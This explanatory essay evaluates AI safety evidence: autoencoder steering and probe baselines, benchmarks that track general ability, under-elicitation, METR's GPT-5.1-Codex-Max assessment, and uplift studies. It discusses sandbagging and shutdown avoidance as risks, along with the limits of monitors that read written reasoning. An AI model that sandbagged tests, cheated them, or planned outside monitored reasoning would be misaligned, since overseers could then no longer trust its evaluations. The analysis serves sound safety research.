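Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders. They labelled features using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking and law. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and ran the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model.

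Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with the published LoRA scores instead of re-running LoRA, and the new topics seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Easier topics probably don't explain the whole improvement, because features also came much closer to prompting on the rating for the concept alone. But testing the best-matched features shows only what a good feature can do, not whether an autoencoder has one for a concept that matters to a safety team, such as deception.

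Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to understand how a model works. But if a company wants to control a model's behaviour, a prompt is the obvious alternative, and a method that performs worse needs some other advantage.

Steering may have an advantage over prompting because a user may be able to get a model to ignore its prompt, but AxBench didn't include hostile users. Any defence needs testing against strong opponents, which is why Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses in-house as hundreds of outside testers had found.

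### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested detection more thoroughly, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, with ten settings tried for each.

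The team tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the five baselines would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and then tested it on new data. With plenty of training data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. The team tested these conditions because autoencoder features are supposed to be meaningful already, which might make them more useful when data is scarce or unreliable. The probes also often did worse than a simple baseline when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score dropped to 0.64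 when the team translated the text into French.

These results conflicted with an earlier report from Anthropic researchers that autoencoder probes were slightly better. The earlier study used only one dataset, and its baseline may have been weak. For the autoencoder probes, it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and for the baseline it did the same with each number in the raw activations. Taking the maximum suits features better, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own.

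Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on 60 of their datasets. Taking the highest values raised the autoencoder probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline could learn which parts of the text to focus on. More than half of the apparent wins had depended on a baseline that was matched in form but poorly suited to its data.

One result did favour autoencoders. A single feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences helped the team discover that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

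### Changes of direction at two laboratories

Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team, which included three of Kantamneni's co-authors, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) that it would turn to practical problems and measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

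Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what Anthropic needs rather than cases where simple baselines won. Anthropic wants to investigate misbehaviour by its models and catch it as it happens. The easiest way is to read a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. If this baseline gets worse, tools that read activations will become more valuable even if they don't improve.

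Anthropic has reported that, in a test, AI agents with one such tool did better than the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes the tool, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The evidence comes from the tool's developers, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

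### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety score can also rise without any safety method. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 general benchmarks into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores are better on every safety benchmark in the table.

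| Benchmark | Property tested | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
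| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks mainly tracked general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress in safety. The larger model may repeat fewer misconceptions, but the score doesn't show that any safety work caused the improvement. A better baseline would be an equally capable model without the safety work.

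The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds a penalty for inaccuracy to the calibration error. Suppose one model gives every answer with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, while another gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the formula that Ren and colleagues use gives them scores of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. On a test of general knowledge, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

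The moderate correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%. The models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes high correlations more likely than they would be among today's leading models.

A benchmark can correlate weakly with ability and still be bad. An agent that does nothing never causes harm, so it can get full marks on a test that only counts harmful actions. Of the nine fields in the audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, safety had the largest share of benchmark tasks with major faults. About half of the issues in the safety benchmarks concerned grading, which often relies on a language model's judgement.

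### Weak tests that make a model look safe

When a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, a weak test has the opposite effect from the one it has on a claim of progress. An untuned baseline scores too low, which makes a new method look better. A model that testers haven't pushed hard enough also scores too low, which makes it look safer:

apparent safety margin = true safety margin + ability the test failed to bring out

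Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, which includes choosing a scaffold, writing prompts, providing tools and allowing enough computing. These choices can greatly affect scores. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, rose from 42% to 78% in a different scaffold. A company has a commercial reason to get the most out of its model on a programming benchmark, but less reason to do so in a test that could delay the model's release.

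The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time, someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If it fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Their tests should match both the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage and the scaffolds and tools that developers expect people to use with the model. This standard is sensible, but outsiders can check whether a developer meets it only if the developer or an independent tester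 discloses the details of the tests.

### What METR disclosed about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives many of these details. In it, METR concludes that continued development along the current trend was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers within six months: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help.

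The model had a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever allowed. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result much. METR also tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, and both appeared to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. The time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes when METR both removed faulty tasks and counted successful cheating as success.

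METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance by April 2026. It combined its uncertainty about the current time horizon with a range of past growth rates, and assumed that OpenAI might already have had similar models for 60 days. The upper estimate was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to pose either danger.

That leaves some room for poor elicitation, but not much. METR's scaffold gave a horizon at least 2.7 times as long as OpenAI's did. If another scaffold improved on METR's by the same factor, the upper estimate would rise to about 36 hours, beyond the range METR had judged safe. METR thought such a large improvement unlikely, and its scaffold had already gone through many rounds of refinement.

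Within three months, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close to the forecast's limit, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's forecast was for OpenAI's models, so this doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a projection that seemed extreme was not overcautious.

METR also checked 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and found no sign of it. The automated monitor it used for many of them had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. But a monitor that reads reasoning can't detect a plan that the model never writes down. According to Lindsey, the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.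 The same check would therefore be less reassuring for these newer models.

Other parts of the assessment relied on statements from OpenAI that METR didn't verify. The company said that it had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance, and that it hadn't suppressed any relevant abilities. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

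METR also had little time. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Most published safety tests disclose less than this one, so readers can't tell where the tests are weak.

### What a model adds to existing tools

A model that can help with something dangerous may still add little risk if people could do the same thing without it. Testing this requires an uplift study, which compares people working with the model to a control group working without it. METR's definition of the first danger includes such a baseline, since the tenfold acceleration is relative to researchers without AI assistance.

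In early 2025, METR ran a controlled study of uplift with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each one. The tasks done without AI served as the control, and the developers could still use all their ordinary software on them. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. If METR had relied on those estimates instead of a control, it might have reported a substantial gain.

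METR used this result to support its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the result suggests that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee large uplift. METR also argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation. If people need a share r of the original working time to review the AI's work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/r. Reviewing code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, which keeps the speed-up below tenfold.

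The experiment was less informative about people who knew the code less well or had more practice with AI tools. Its result also applies only to the tools available then, well before the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026.

The same design can measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks, but small studies can miss a real effect. Suppose 20 people work with a model and 20 without it, and 20% of the control group succeed. If the model doubles the true success rate to 40%, the study will fail to find a significant difference about 70% of the time. The model would have to triple the rate to 60% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A finding of no significant uplift can therefore mean that the model adds little risk or that the study was too small.

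A control group that can use last year's model shows how much the new model adds, while a control group with no AI shows the total effect of AI. If each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, every company can truthfully say that its latest model adds only a little, even though the five together have made success 3.7 times as likely.

### What to look for in a safety claim

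Missing information doesn't make a claim false, but it leaves the reader relying on the developer's judgement. These are the most useful details to look for:

| Claim | Details that support it |
|---|---|
| "This safety method works" | Results for a good prompt and a simple probe that had the same examples; the score expected from general ability alone; tests against people trying to defeat the method |
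| "This model can't do it" | The scaffold, tools, budget and number of tries; evidence that more of each wouldn't help much; which of the developer's statements an outsider verified; the date after which the result no longer applies |
| "This model adds little risk" | What the control group could use; how skilled the other group was with the model; the smallest uplift that the study could reliably detect; a comparison with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model |
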